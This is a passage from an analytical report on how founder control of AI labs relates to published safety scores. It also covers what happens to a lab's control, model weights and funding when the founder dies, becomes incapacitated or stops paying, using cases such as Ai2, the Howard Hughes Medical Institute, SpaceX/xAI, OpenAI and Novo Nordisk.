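| China's generative AI rules | Users in mainland China | Do not apply | Do not apply unless the lab offers a public service there |
| US consumer protection law | Customers and other users | Very unlikely to apply | Could apply if the lab misled or injured users |
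| US securities disclosure rules | Public shares | Do not apply | Do not apply |
| SB 53, whistleblower chapter | Employees and computing power | Applies, and employees can sue | Applies, and employees can sue |

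## How ownership compares with measured safety practice

Several research groups have scored AI companies on safety. Labs controlled by one founder score far below Anthropic and OpenAI, but about as well as ordinary investor-backed companies. This is weak evidence about the effects of founder control, because the scores cover few labs and mostly measure what companies publish.

### What the scores measure

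In 2023, the White House persuaded leading AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, such as testing their models for dangers and protecting them from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored the 16 companies that had signed, using only what each had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 and Apple lowest at 13.

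A company could earn points without doing much. Several got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images although they made neither. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents some abuse from being detected. A company could also lose points by not disclosing something it did well. Eleven companies, including Meta, scored zero on protecting their models from theft, but a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret.

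Stelling and colleagues scored only the text of twelve safety frameworks. They used 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. Scores ranged from 8 to 34 per cent, with a median of 18. A framework that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent. The researchers' organisation, SaferAI, had helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third, so the scoring may be biased.

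A good safety framework does not guarantee good conduct. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card (a report on a model's tests and limitations), although it had committed to sharing its test results. Grok 4 also exceeded the limits on cyberattack capabilities in xAI's draft framework. xAI left those limits out of the final version, which it published a month after releasing Grok 4.

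The July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* covers more than documents. It graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, using evidence collected up to 3 June. Seven outside experts each graded the domains they knew best and chose their own weights for the indicators. The institute averaged the grades on a scale where an A is worth 4 points and anything below 0.7 is a fail. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and the French lab Mistral failed.

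This index comes closest to measuring conduct, because it includes safety tests of the companies' models and a record of serious incidents. But it depends heavily on disclosure. When the institute scored whistleblowing policies, for example, it gave zero wherever it had no information. Five companies, including Meta, answered its questionnaire. xAI, which had answered in 2025, did not, nor did DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral. The institute also campaigns on AI policy, and companies score higher on one indicator if they endorse the institute's own call to prohibit superintelligence.

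### Scores grouped by who controls the lab

The table groups companies by who controlled them when the researchers collected their evidence. It leaves out Palantir, whose three founders share control, and G42, which has close ties to Abu Dhabi's rulers, because neither fits any group. xAI appears under "one founder", although it is now part of SpaceX.

| Who controls the company | White House commitments (out of 100) | Safety frameworks (out of 100) | AI Safety Index (an A is 4) |
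|---|---|---|---|
| One founder | Meta 67 | Meta 21, xAI 16; average 18.5 | Meta 1.32, xAI 0.65, DeepSeek 0.47; average 0.81 |
| A trust or nonprofit | OpenAI 83, Anthropic 80; average 82 | Anthropic 34, OpenAI 33; average 33.5 | Anthropic 2.66, OpenAI 2.28; average 2.47 |
| A large parent company | Google 77 | Google DeepMind 20 | Google DeepMind 2.01, Alibaba Cloud 0.87; average 1.44 |
| Dispersed shareholders or investors | Eleven companies, from Apple at 13 to Microsoft at 73; average about 45 | Microsoft 18, Amazon 18, Nvidia 16, Magic 11, Naver 10, Cohere 8; average 13.5 | Z.ai 0.88, Mistral 0.33; average 0.61 |

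Some of these placements are uncertain because start-ups such as Magic, Cohere and Mistral do not fully disclose who holds their votes. One of them could have a controlling founder.

Labs controlled by a trust or nonprofit score highest on all three measures. Founder-controlled labs score slightly higher than companies with dispersed shareholders or investors on the safety frameworks and the index. They also score higher on the White House commitments, but Meta is the only founder-controlled company in that comparison.

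Comparing the index's overall scores by ownership is partly circular, because labs score higher on one indicator if their legal structure puts safety ahead of profit. However, the comparison changes little if the whole governance domain is left out. The averages are then about 2.4 for the trust and nonprofit labs, 1.5 for those with a large parent, 0.8 for the founder-controlled labs and 0.7 for the investor-backed ones.

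Founder-controlled labs look worse in the "current harms" domain, the closest to a measure of conduct. Meta and DeepSeek got a D− and xAI got an F. Of the other six companies, five got a C− or better and Mistral failed. Reviewers cited Grok's sexualised images and a $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety. This is the strongest evidence against founder-controlled labs in any of the three sources, although OpenAI and Google also face lawsuits over users' deaths.

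Published research is another sign of a lab's safety practice. The institute counted 127 pieces of technical safety research by the nine companies from 2023 to May 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced 114 of them, Meta nine and Alibaba Cloud four. xAI and DeepSeek published none, but Z.ai and Mistral didn't publish any either.

A higher score does not guarantee that a lab will keep its promises. The four labs with the highest scores in the index are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and they cover three of the table's four ownership groups. According to the Future of Life Institute, all four have weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do.

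### How much nine labs can show

The three founder-controlled labs in the index average 0.81, and the other six average 1.5. Chance could easily produce a gap like this, since 13 of the 84 possible groups of three labs (15 per cent) average 0.81 or less.

The averages also depend on which labs are included. Without Meta, the founder-controlled average falls to 0.56, below the investor-backed average of 0.61. Without xAI, it rises to 0.90. The data therefore cannot show whether founder-controlled labs do better or worse than investor-backed ones.

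Research on ownership in other industries can use far larger samples. Dyck, Lins and colleagues (2025) studied carbon emissions at 3,769 companies in 35 countries. About 55 per cent of these, or roughly 2,070, had a controlling owner, according to *Controlled Firms Preferences and Carbon Emissions* (2026). With that many companies, researchers can allow for differences between industries and countries, which they can't do properly with nine AI labs.

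A lab's age fits the failing grades better than its ownership does. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all started in 2023, and every other company in the index is older. New labs may have had less time to hire safety staff, write policies and publish research. Mistral's score supports this explanation because it is the lowest in the index, and no single founder is known to control the company.

Differences between countries explain less of the gap, because founder-controlled labs score lower within each country too. Among the Chinese companies, DeepSeek scored 0.47, while Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud scored 0.88 and 0.87. Among the American companies, Meta and xAI averaged 0.99, compared with 2.32 for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which has an American parent. The index includes no ordinary investor-backed American lab, so it cannot show whether Anthropic and OpenAI do well because no single founder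 controls them, because a trust or nonprofit does, or because people who cared about safety founded them.

Publishing models for anyone to download may also lower a lab's scores. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that such models did worst in a comparison of how AI systems behave as agents. DeepSeek publishes its models, but so do Mistral, Z.ai and Alibaba, so poor results for open models don't necessarily reflect founder control.

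#### The labs that nobody scores

DeepSeek is the only founder-financed lab in the table, and it had not yet taken outside money when the institute finished collecting evidence. One lab is not enough to show how founder financing affects safety, especially because DeepSeek is also young, Chinese and committed to open models.

Researchers tend to score labs that have already made promises or released products. Wang and colleagues could not score xAI or DeepSeek because neither had signed the White House commitments. The Future of Life Institute mainly chooses companies that have released some of the most capable models, so it has not graded Prometheus, which has no public product. It did keep DeepSeek for one more edition, although the company's models had fallen out of the top ten at the time of selection.

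A founder who fully funds a lab can keep it out of these rankings by releasing nothing. An investor-backed lab can do the same for a while, but its investors will eventually want a product to sell. The labs with the fewest outside checks may therefore be missing from the data, which could make founder-controlled labs look better or worse than they are.

### Labs that break the pattern

Meta is the clearest exception among founder-controlled labs. It scored above the median for safety frameworks and came fourth in the index, ahead of both investor-backed companies. On the White House commitments, it tied with Amazon. Both belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for leading AI developers. The forum's six members took the top six places and averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the other ten companies. Membership therefore distinguished high scorers from low scorers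 far better than founder control could, perhaps because the members are large companies with staff to write and publish safety policies.

Google DeepMind is a partial exception because Alphabet has two controlling founders. Counting it as founder-controlled raises the average index score of founder-controlled labs from 0.81 to 1.11 and narrows their gap with the remaining labs from 0.69 points to 0.29.

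xAI's framework is also stronger in places than its overall score suggests. Stelling and colleagues gave it 31 per cent for describing how an AI disaster might happen, second only to Meta's 41. It also narrowly beat Google DeepMind on governance, by 16 per cent to 12. But xAI scored just 5 per cent for its plans to reduce the risks, the lowest of the twelve companies.

Rankings can change while control stays the same. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) covered the previous edition of the index, in which xAI came fourth and Meta sixth. Seven months later, Meta was fourth and xAI seventh. Mark Zuckerberg controlled Meta and Elon Musk controlled xAI throughout. Meta had published a more detailed framework, while xAI had stopped answering the questionnaire and faced the scandal over Grok's images.

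The leading labs compare differently when judged only on transparency. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, covering topics such as what data they trained on and how people used their models. xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14 points. Midjourney makes an image generator, and its founder, David Holz, has run it without outside investors. Anthropic, Google, Amazon and OpenAI averaged about 40, while Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba averaged 30.

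IBM was the most transparent company, with 95 points, followed by Writer and AI21 Labs. All three sell mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues found that companies focused on business customers were consistently more open than those serving consumers. This fits the idea that customers can act as an outside check, but it doesn't prove it. Companies that wrote their own transparency reports also scored much higher, and a company that wants a good score will put more effort into its report.

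Meta's record in the same ranking shows that a founder-controlled company can be open or secretive. Among the six companies scored in all three editions, Meta came first in 2023 and last in 2025. The change may show how quickly a founder can reverse a policy, but OpenAI, which is controlled by a nonprofit, also fell over the same period, from second to second-last.

### Pollution and workplace injuries in other industries

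There seems to be no reliable estimate, in AI or elsewhere, of how much control by a single founder changes the rate of safety or legal violations. The closest evidence is about pollution and workplace injuries.

Knowledge at Wharton's *How a Firm's Ownership Structure Dictates Its Pollution Footprint* describes research by the economist Arthur van Benthem and others, who concluded that "ownership concentration leads to more emissions". An owner of 20 per cent of a company bears 20 per cent of the cost of making it cleaner, but gets the same environmental benefit as everyone else. A shareholder with a tiny stake gets that benefit almost for free, so has more reason to vote for the change.

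The same reasoning might apply to AI safety. Suppose delaying a model for more tests costs a lab $1 billion. Liang Wenfeng, who owns 84 per cent of DeepSeek, would bear $840 million of that, while Zuckerberg, who owns about 13 per cent of Meta, would bear about $130 million. A disaster could threaten them both equally, so Zuckerberg would have more reason to accept the delay.

On this theory, a founder's share of the equity matters more than the number of votes the founder holds. Musk's stake of more than 40 per cent in SpaceX falls between the other two founders' stakes. The three labs' scores in the AI Safety Index follow the predicted order, with Meta highest and DeepSeek lowest. But three labs would fall into that order by chance one time in six, and the theory leaves out how seriously each founder takes the danger.

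Evidence on special voting shares is mixed. Dual-class companies have, on average, done worse on environmental measures than similar companies with one class of shares. But companies with dominant, long-term owners have responded more strongly when the stock market rewarded environmental spending. Neither result shows what a controlling founder does when safety conflicts with profit.

Pressure from investors can also make a company less safe. American companies that only just meet analysts' profit forecasts have higher rates of workplace injury and illness than those that miss the forecasts or beat them comfortably. One explanation is that managers cut safety spending or rush work to reach the target. A founder who can ignore such forecasts has less reason to do this, which supports the argument that founder control can let a company be more patient.

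## What happens when the founder dies or leaves

A founder may make a lab patient or reckless, but only while alive and in charge. After that, what happens to each of the founder's powers depends on its legal form. The table shows what usually happens under American law.

| What the founder had | If the founder dies | If the founder is alive but incapable |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in the founder's own name | They go to the people named in the will or, without a will, to relatives in an order set by state law. An executor votes them in the meantime. | The founder still owns them. An agent the founder chose earlier, or a guardian chosen by a court, votes them. |
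| Shares in a trust | The trust keeps them, and the next trustee votes them. | The next trustee votes them once the founder meets the trust's own test of incapacity. |
| A board seat or the post of chief executive | It falls vacant, and the board or the shareholders fill it. | The founder keeps it until someone with the power to do so removes them. |
| A right to appoint directors | It passes with the shares if it belongs to them. A right granted to the founder by name usually ends. | Someone else can use it only if the governing documents allow this. |
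| A habit of paying the lab's budget each year | It ends. | It ends, unless the founder's agent has authority to make gifts. |

The last row matters most to nonprofit labs. A signed pledge can be a debt that the founder's estate must pay, but a founder who simply covers the budget each year has made no commitment to fund the next year. The executor must pay the estate's debts and follow the will, and normally cannot keep donating just because the founder did.

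A trained AI model consists of its weights, which are the billions of numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. The lab normally owns them, and the founder's death doesn't change that. But control over them passes to whoever can then choose the lab's leaders, even if that person knows nothing about AI.

### Ai2 after Paul Allen

From 2014, Allen financed Ai2 through Vulcan, the company that ran his investments and projects. After he died in October 2018, his sister Jody Allen took charge of his estate. Little changed at Ai2 for several years. In 2023, GeekWire's *Apple machine learning leader Ali Farhadi named CEO of Allen Institute* still described Vulcan as Ai2's main backer, although Ai2 had begun to find other funders and earn more from its start-up incubator.

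Allen had also left instructions for a new foundation, the Fund for Science and Technology. The Spokesman-Review reports that it began in 2022 and spent three years quietly choosing its first grantees. When it launched publicly in August 2025, it had $3.1 billion and a mandate to spend at least $500 million over four years on bioscience, the environment and AI. Splitting that minimum equally among the three fields would give AI about $42 million a year. The fund became Ai2's main backer, but Ai2 was now one of many organisations it supported.

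On 12 March 2026, Ai2 told its staff of about 200 that its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, was leaving. The board's chair, Bill Hilf, said Farhadi wanted to work on the largest models, and told GeekWire that it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". Companies were spending billions of dollars a year on computing power, and Hilf said the board had to ask whether charitable money was best spent trying to keep up.

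Later that month, GeekWire reported a second reason, citing unnamed people with knowledge of the situation. They said the fund was replacing Ai2's overall annual budget with a process in which Ai2 would submit proposals. They expected the fund to favour practical uses of AI over building general-purpose open models.

Farhadi and at least nine colleagues joined Microsoft. They included the core of the team behind OLMo, Ai2's main family of language models, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft adds more former Ai2 researchers to its superintelligence team*. Ai2 called this "a small number of departures". Ten people are about 5 per cent of the staff, but few others at Ai2 had their experience of training a large model from start to finish.

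#### The fund's account and Ai2's

The fund replied that Ai2's "work and mission remain the same" and that the fund was still developing its own strategy. Ai2 also said its mission had not changed. Both replies are consistent with the report about proposals, since a funder can become more selective about how a lab pursues its mission without changing the mission. Hilf added that Ai2 had full funding for every programme planned for 2026, so the researchers did not leave for lack of money.

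Nathan Lambert's account of leaving Ai2 is consistent with both versions. Lambert, who helped lead the later stages of training for the Olmo models, left in June 2026. He wrote in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* that changes had clearly been coming since the release of Olmo 3 in November 2025, and that he never got another big project of that kind started. But he did not blame the fund, and he thought Ai2 still had plenty of resources for important research.

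Allen's death was probably not the only cause. Training a leading model became far more expensive after 2018, and Allen might have decided to stop competing even if he had lived. He could equally have spent several times as much, because the money was his own and he had a fortune of about $20 billion. The fund's directors have less freedom because they must serve its stated purposes and divide its money among three fields.

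Jody Allen chairs the fund's board, leads the estate and, according to Ai2's *About us*, also sits on Ai2's board. Ai2 therefore kept its connection to its founder's family, but it lost a backer who could approve a whole year's work without comparing it with a cancer project.

The fund's leadership has been unsettled. Its first chief executive, Lynda Stuart, left in May 2026, nine months after the public launch, and GeekWire reported that nobody gave a reason. Steve Ballmer, the former head of Microsoft, had left its board in March. *Tech Moves* (Bishop, 2026) reported that the fund named its first chief investment officer in September. The fund may become much richer, because Allen directed that the proceeds from selling his sports teams go to philanthropy, and it expects to manage a large part of that money. A sale approved in March reportedly valued one team, the Portland Trail Blazers,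 at $4.25 billion.

#### Ai2 at the end of 2026

Peter Clark, a founding member of Ai2, became interim chief executive in March 2026, a job he also held after the first chief executive left in 2022. The board was still looking for a permanent leader in May. Ai2 did not mention an appointment in the announcements it published between August and November, so Clark probably still runs it.

Ai2 is still working on open models. In October it released Olmo-core 3, software for training large models. The US National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia are providing $152 million over five years for open models that scientists can use, and a new computing cluster for that project began running in the spring. Google is giving about $5 million, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits, for a climate model (Bishop (2026), *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*).

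The fund's other grants suggest a preference for applied work. It is supporting a nearly $95 million project to design biological molecules with AI. Of that, $46.1 million goes to the Allen Institute, a separate bioscience organisation that Allen also founded (Axios' *Seattle science powerhouses bet big on AI-designed biology* (2026)).

Ai2 publishes its models, so it had no secret weights to protect when its researchers left. The same events would be more worrying at a lab that had trained a dangerous model and kept it private. The people who understood the model could be working for a competitor within weeks, while the weights stayed with a smaller team. A funder that chooses among proposals might see little reason to pay for guarding a model that nobody uses. Storing the weights costs almost nothing, but protecting them from a capable thief requires skilled staff every year. A founder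 who wanted that protection to continue would have to set aside money specifically for it.

The reported change in Ai2's funding came more than seven years after Allen's death. In 2021, the succession would have looked like a success. A founder's death can take years to affect a lab because an estate often continues existing payments until a permanent institution takes over and makes its own plans.

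### Howard Hughes and his medical institute

Ai2's founder left instructions, but the aviation and film tycoon Howard Hughes left none that a court would accept, even though he controlled one of America's largest defence contractors through a charity.

Hughes set up the Howard Hughes Medical Institute in Delaware in 1953 and gave it all the shares of Hughes Aircraft, which made radar, missiles and later satellites. He made himself the only trustee, so there was no board to challenge his decisions. The institute funded some good medical research, but spent so little relative to the company's value that critics called it a tax shelter.

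Hughes's incapacity was a problem long before he died. He spent most of his last decade shut away in hotel rooms, addicted to painkillers and communicating mainly through aides. He remained the institute's sole trustee throughout, and nobody inside it had the power to replace him.

Howard Hughes died in April 1976. Dozens of supposed wills appeared, including one that left a sixteenth of his fortune to a petrol station owner, which a Nevada jury rejected as a forgery in 1978. His personal estate eventually went to relatives, but they did not inherit Hughes Aircraft because the Howard Hughes Medical Institute owned it. The harder question was who could now appoint the institute's trustees.

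Executives whom Hughes had chosen ran the institute while lawyers argued over this. Delaware's attorney general took the matter to the state's Court of Chancery, which decided in 1984 that it could appoint the trustees itself. It chose eight, including a cousin of Hughes and one of his former aides, but also the president of the University of Chicago and a former director of the US National Institutes of Health.

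In 1985 the new board sold Hughes Aircraft to General Motors for about $5.2 billion, which turned the institute from the owner of a defence company into one of the richest medical charities in the world. In 1987 the institute settled a long dispute with the tax authorities by paying $35 million and promising to spend an extra $500 million on its charitable work over ten years. The trustees now choose their own successors. The institute has more than $20 billion, and by most measures it has done far more for medicine since its founder's death than it did under him.

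This is the best evidence that a founder's death can make an organisation more accountable. It happened because the institute was a charity, so an attorney general had standing to bring the case and a judge could choose trustees for their competence. If Hughes had owned Hughes Aircraft personally, his relatives would have inherited it, and no judge would have asked whether they were suitable.

The eight-year wait would be a serious problem for a lab with dangerous model weights. The lab would go through several generations of AI before it had an undisputed board. In December 2018, eight years before the end of 2026, OpenAI had not yet released GPT-2, which could barely keep a story consistent for a page. During the wait, the lab's managers could release, sell or continue training its models, and nobody above them would have a clear right to stop them. An attorney general could ask a court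 for a temporary order, but would first have to know what the lab had.

The trustees sold Hughes Aircraft because a charity should not depend on one company, and they needed a good price. The government kept control of the company's most sensitive work, since American companies need official clearance to handle classified projects and can lose it if their owners are unsuitable. No such rule generally covers the weights of a commercial AI model, so trustees who sold a lab to protect the charity's finances might pass a dangerous model to the highest bidder.

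### Musk's shares in SpaceX

SpaceX's Class B shares carry ten votes each but normally lose their extra votes when sold. Shares also change hands when their owner dies, so whether Musk's heirs would receive the extra votes depends on the exceptions to this rule.

According to *Reading SpaceX's S-1*, an analysis of the company's registration statement, the rule covers gifts, pledges and transfers "by operation of law" as well as sales. But Class B shares keep their ten votes if they go to:

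- members of Musk's family;
- trusts, partnerships or companies that Musk or his family controls;
- certain charitable trusts;
- retirement accounts.

Musk can therefore leave control of SpaceX, and with it xAI, to his family. In a letter to SpaceX, the Council of Institutional Investors (CII, 2026) objected to the Class B holders' right to elect most of the directors. That right would also pass to his family, and it has no time limit. Anthropic's Class F share, by contrast, expires once too few of the company's co-founders or their successors remain.

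The rule that only Class B holders can remove the chief executive mentions Musk by name, so it probably would not protect a child who inherited his shares and took over the job. This would matter little in practice while the family could replace most of the directors.

#### How the votes might divide

SpaceX has not named Musk's heirs or trustees, so investors cannot tell whether control would go to one person or several, or whether any of them has ever worked in AI. Bebchuk and Kastiel note that the same people might also take over if he became incapacitated.

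SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the June amendment, lists about 5.7 billion Class B shares, nearly all of them Musk's. If ten heirs inherited equal parts of his holding, any six could together choose most of SpaceX's board. If they split five against five, the other Class B holders would decide, although they own less than 4 per cent of the company. A single trustee voting the whole block would avoid this deadlock but would have as much power as Musk.

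If Musk left all his shares to people outside the permitted group, each share would then carry only one vote. The remaining Class B holders would elect 51 per cent of the board by themselves, giving control of one of the world's largest companies to early insiders whom nobody had chosen for that role.

Estate taxes might not loosen the family's control either. The United States taxes most of a very large estate at 40 per cent unless it goes to a spouse or to charity. If Musk's heirs had to sell 40 per cent of his SpaceX shares and sold the one-vote shares first, they would still hold roughly 70 per cent of all the votes.

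Musk's incapacity could cause more trouble than his death. He would still be chief executive and chairman, and whoever voted his shares would have to decide whether he was fit to continue. That person might be a relative or an employee who depended on him. He could arrange in advance for an independent expert to vote the shares in an emergency, but *Reading SpaceX's S-1* notes that granting a proxy, the right to vote someone else's shares, counts as a transfer. The shares might then lose their extra votes unless another exception applied.

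The heirs would also control xAI's model weights. xAI has published the weights of some older Grok models, and a new controller could order it to publish a current one or sell a copy. A careful heir could instead improve xAI's safety practices within days. Outsiders cannot know which is more likely, and SpaceX's other shareholders could not prevent either. The most useful disclosure would be the name of the person who could give such an order the day after Musk's death.

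It is unclear who would control DeepSeek if its founder, Liang Wenfeng, died or left. He owns about 84 per cent of the company, and under Chinese company law an heir normally takes a dead shareholder's place unless the company's charter provides otherwise. A successor would control DeepSeek's unpublished models and decide whether to keep publishing, but nobody can control the models it has already published.

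### Who would have inherited OpenAI

OpenAI's founders discussed succession in 2017 while negotiating over a for-profit arm. Musk wanted a majority of the shares. Co-founder Ilya Sutskever told him in an email that the proposed terms could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI" (an AI as capable as people at most work).

According to press reports of testimony in the 2026 trial between Musk and OpenAI, the others also asked what would happen to this control if Musk died, and he suggested it might pass to his children. OpenAI had given a similar account before the trial. Both versions come from Musk's opponents, who were recalling a conversation almost nine years old. The jury decided the case on timing, so it did not have to judge whether the story was true. Even if Musk did say this, he may have been thinking aloud.

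The story is plausible mainly because Musk's reported answer describes what usually happens. People tend to leave their property, including shares, to their children. If Musk had received a majority of OpenAI's shares and made no special plan, his family would probably have inherited control of the lab. His co-founders could have worried about this without suspecting him of dynastic ambitions.

OpenAI's present structure avoids part of the problem because the foundation's directors choose the company's board and cannot bequeath that power to relatives. If Sam Altman died, the board would appoint another chief executive. It would still have to decide quickly who could authorise the release of a powerful model or approve access to its weights. Without a written plan, the board might leave those decisions to whichever executive was available.

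### Foundation ownership at Novo Nordisk

Some founders plan for their death or departure by giving control of the company to a foundation. Denmark has many such companies, and the best known is Novo Nordisk, which makes Ozempic and Wegovy. The brothers who started one of its two predecessor companies in the 1920s set up a foundation in 1951 to own it. In 1989, that foundation merged with the foundation of the other predecessor, which had been a rival.

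The Novo Nordisk Foundation now holds about 28 per cent of the company's shares but about 77 per cent of the votes, through super-voting shares that its rules forbid it to sell. No founder's heir can inherit those votes. The foundation's board fills most of its own vacancies, and employees elect some of its members. The Danish Business Authority, a government agency, supervises the foundation and can remove directors who neglect their duties.

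The German engineering company Bosch separates profits from voting power more completely. A charitable foundation owns about 94 per cent of the shares but has no votes. A separate body, made up largely of current and former business leaders, has about 93 per cent of the votes and almost no claim on the profits. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust works on a similar principle, but it elects a majority of the directors instead of holding most of the votes.

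#### How long such companies last

Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School and his colleagues have found that Danish foundation-owned companies replace their managers less often, borrow less and last longer than comparable firms. By one widely quoted estimate, about 60 per cent of them survive for 40 years, compared with about 10 per cent of other companies.

Much of this difference may come from which companies founders give away. Suppose one company in five reaches the age of 20, and half of those reach 40. Then 10 per cent of all new companies reach 40. But if founders gave only 20-year-old companies to foundations, 50 per cent of those would reach 40, even if the foundations did nothing to help. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing companies of similar age and size, but they cannot easily measure how promising a company looked to its founder.

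Long survival also doesn't show that a lab is safe. A drug company that lasts a century has probably avoided mistakes that would have ruined it, which gives some reason to expect caution. But an AI lab could last just as long while its accidents harmed other people.

A foundation can act decisively when it disagrees with a company's leaders. In October 2025, after Novo Nordisk had lost ground to its American rival Eli Lilly, its foundation pressed for faster changes to the board, and the chair and six other directors agreed to leave. The foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, a former chief executive of Novo Nordisk, became chair of the company's board in November, and the other shareholders could not have stopped him.

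The Novo Nordisk dispute shows that a foundation can use its votes to remove a board within weeks, but it was about business performance, so it does not show that a foundation would halt a dangerous product. Formal power was not enough for OpenAI's directors in 2023, when most employees opposed them and a rival company offered to hire the entire staff, an offer Novo Nordisk's employees did not have.

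#### Copying the model at an AI lab

A founder could write rules about model weights into a foundation's statutes. The rules might forbid selling or publishing any model that had failed a named test, and require the foundation to pay for protecting the weights before it made any other grant. They would still apply after the founder's death, and a public authority could enforce them. The foundation would need its own technical staff and a right to see the lab's test results, because otherwise its directors would depend on the managers they were supposed to control.

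The directors would also need some way to change the statutes, because a test that identified dangerous models in 2026 may be useless in 2036. If they could replace the test freely, they could also weaken it, so a founder could require the supervising authority or an outside scientific body to agree to any change.

American tax law makes foundation ownership harder to copy. A private foundation and its insiders, including the founder's family, generally may not together hold more than 20 per cent of a company's voting shares. If the founder leaves the foundation more than that, it usually has five years to sell the excess, and the authorities can allow five more. An ordinary private foundation that inherited an entire AI lab might therefore have to sell it.

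Congress created a narrow exception in 2018 for foundations that own all of a company's voting shares. The foundation must not have bought the shares, and the company must give all its net operating profit to charity and stay independent of the donor's family. A founder who owns a whole lab could in principle meet these conditions, but one who has sold voting shares to outside investors could not, unless the foundation also received those shares as gifts.

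## What happens when the founder's money runs out

A lab can lose its funding while its founder is still alive and in charge. Its runway, or how long its money will last, is its cash divided by the gap between its spending and its income. A founder-financed lab usually earns little, so its runway depends on how rich the founder is, how fast costs rise and how long the founder is willing to pay.

### The arithmetic of runway

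The most lasting way to fund a lab is an endowment, a sum that its holder invests and spends slowly. American tax law requires most private foundations to pay out about 5 per cent of their investments each year, and a fund that spends much more than that risks shrinking. Paul Allen's Fund for Science and Technology, the main backer of Ai2, launched with $3.1 billion, so a 5 per cent payout would be $155 million a year.

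A year's payout would not pay for one leading model. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts estimates by the research group Epoch AI up to July 2026 and puts the most expensive training run so far in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Even at $200 million, the lowest figure that fits this description, one run would cost more than the payout.

The final training run is also a small part of the cost. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs for its released models. Most of the rest went to experiments, basic research and generating training data. A lab that divided $155 million the same way would have about $15.5 million for final runs.

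Running a large commercial lab costs far more. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, $155 million would last about a day and a half. *Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen’s final act* (2025) puts the Gates Foundation's endowment at $77 billion, and 5 per cent of that would last about five weeks.

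The comparison is a little unfair, because much of Anthropic's computing serves paying customers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that the company had revenue of $16.3 billion and computing and infrastructure expenses of $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026. A lab with no customers avoids the cost of serving them, but it also has no revenue to help pay for research.

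#### When the fortune falls as costs rise

According to Poleg, the cost of a frontier training run has grown about tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, which means it has roughly doubled each year. Suppose a founder has $20 billion in one company's shares and pays for a lab that costs $1 billion in its first year. The table shows how long the money lasts, ignoring taxes and investment returns.

| | Costs stay at $1 billion a year | Costs double every year |
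|---|---|---|
| The shares keep their value | 20 years | 4.3 years |
| The shares lose half their value before the founder sells any | 10 years | 3.4 years |

How long a founder's money lasts depends mainly on how fast the lab's costs grow. A fortune that would last 20 years at constant costs would last just over four if costs doubled every year, and twice the fortune would add less than a year.

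Costs can also rise while the founder's shares fall. Fortune (2026) reported that by early August 2026, SpaceX's shares had lost roughly half their value since their June peak, while its capital spending had reached $18.4 billion in a single quarter. The two were partly connected, because investors were worried about how much technology companies were spending on AI. A founder who pays for an AI lab by selling technology shares could face the same problem.

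Wealth in shares is also hard to spend quickly. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Musk signed an agreement before SpaceX's listing not to sell any of his shares until 2027. A founder can borrow against shares instead, but lenders may demand repayment or more collateral when the price falls.

An investor-backed lab can raise enough money in advance to keep running for much longer. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand before its listing. The remaining money would have covered more than three years of computing at the third quarter's rate, even if every customer had left.

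### Musk stops giving to OpenAI, 2017–2018

When OpenAI launched in December 2015, it said Musk had committed to eventually giving as much as $1 billion. He acknowledged in court that he had given $38 million, less than 4 per cent of that sum, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). He gave it through quarterly donations and office rent. According to a deposition cited in *I did say that I would commit up to a billion dollars* (2026), he made his last quarterly gift of $5 million in May 2017.

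OpenAI's needs were growing just as Musk's gifts stopped. In July 2017, its co-founder Ilya Sutskever wanted to expand from 600 specialised chips to 5,000, which would cost $12 million plus $5–6 million a year to run them. Four quarterly gifts from Musk would have covered that, with little left for salaries. But Sutskever thought building an AI as capable as people might take almost $10 billion of hardware.

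The founders' talks about a for-profit arm broke down over control. Musk wanted a majority of the shares and the role of chief executive. He proposed a board on which he would appoint four directors and his co-founders three, so that he would "unequivocally have initial control". He said this control would fade as new directors joined, but Altman testified that Musk would not put that in a signed contract, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

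When Sutskever and Greg Brockman objected by email on 20 September 2017, Musk replied nine minutes later that he would "no longer fund OpenAI" until they firmly committed to staying. Otherwise, he wrote, he would be giving them free money to create a start-up. OpenAI (2024) published these emails while Musk was suing it, so it had a reason to choose the ones that helped its case. Musk's complaint about free money still has some force, because his co-founders also wanted shares in the new company, and he testified that they had gone back on terms they had accepted.

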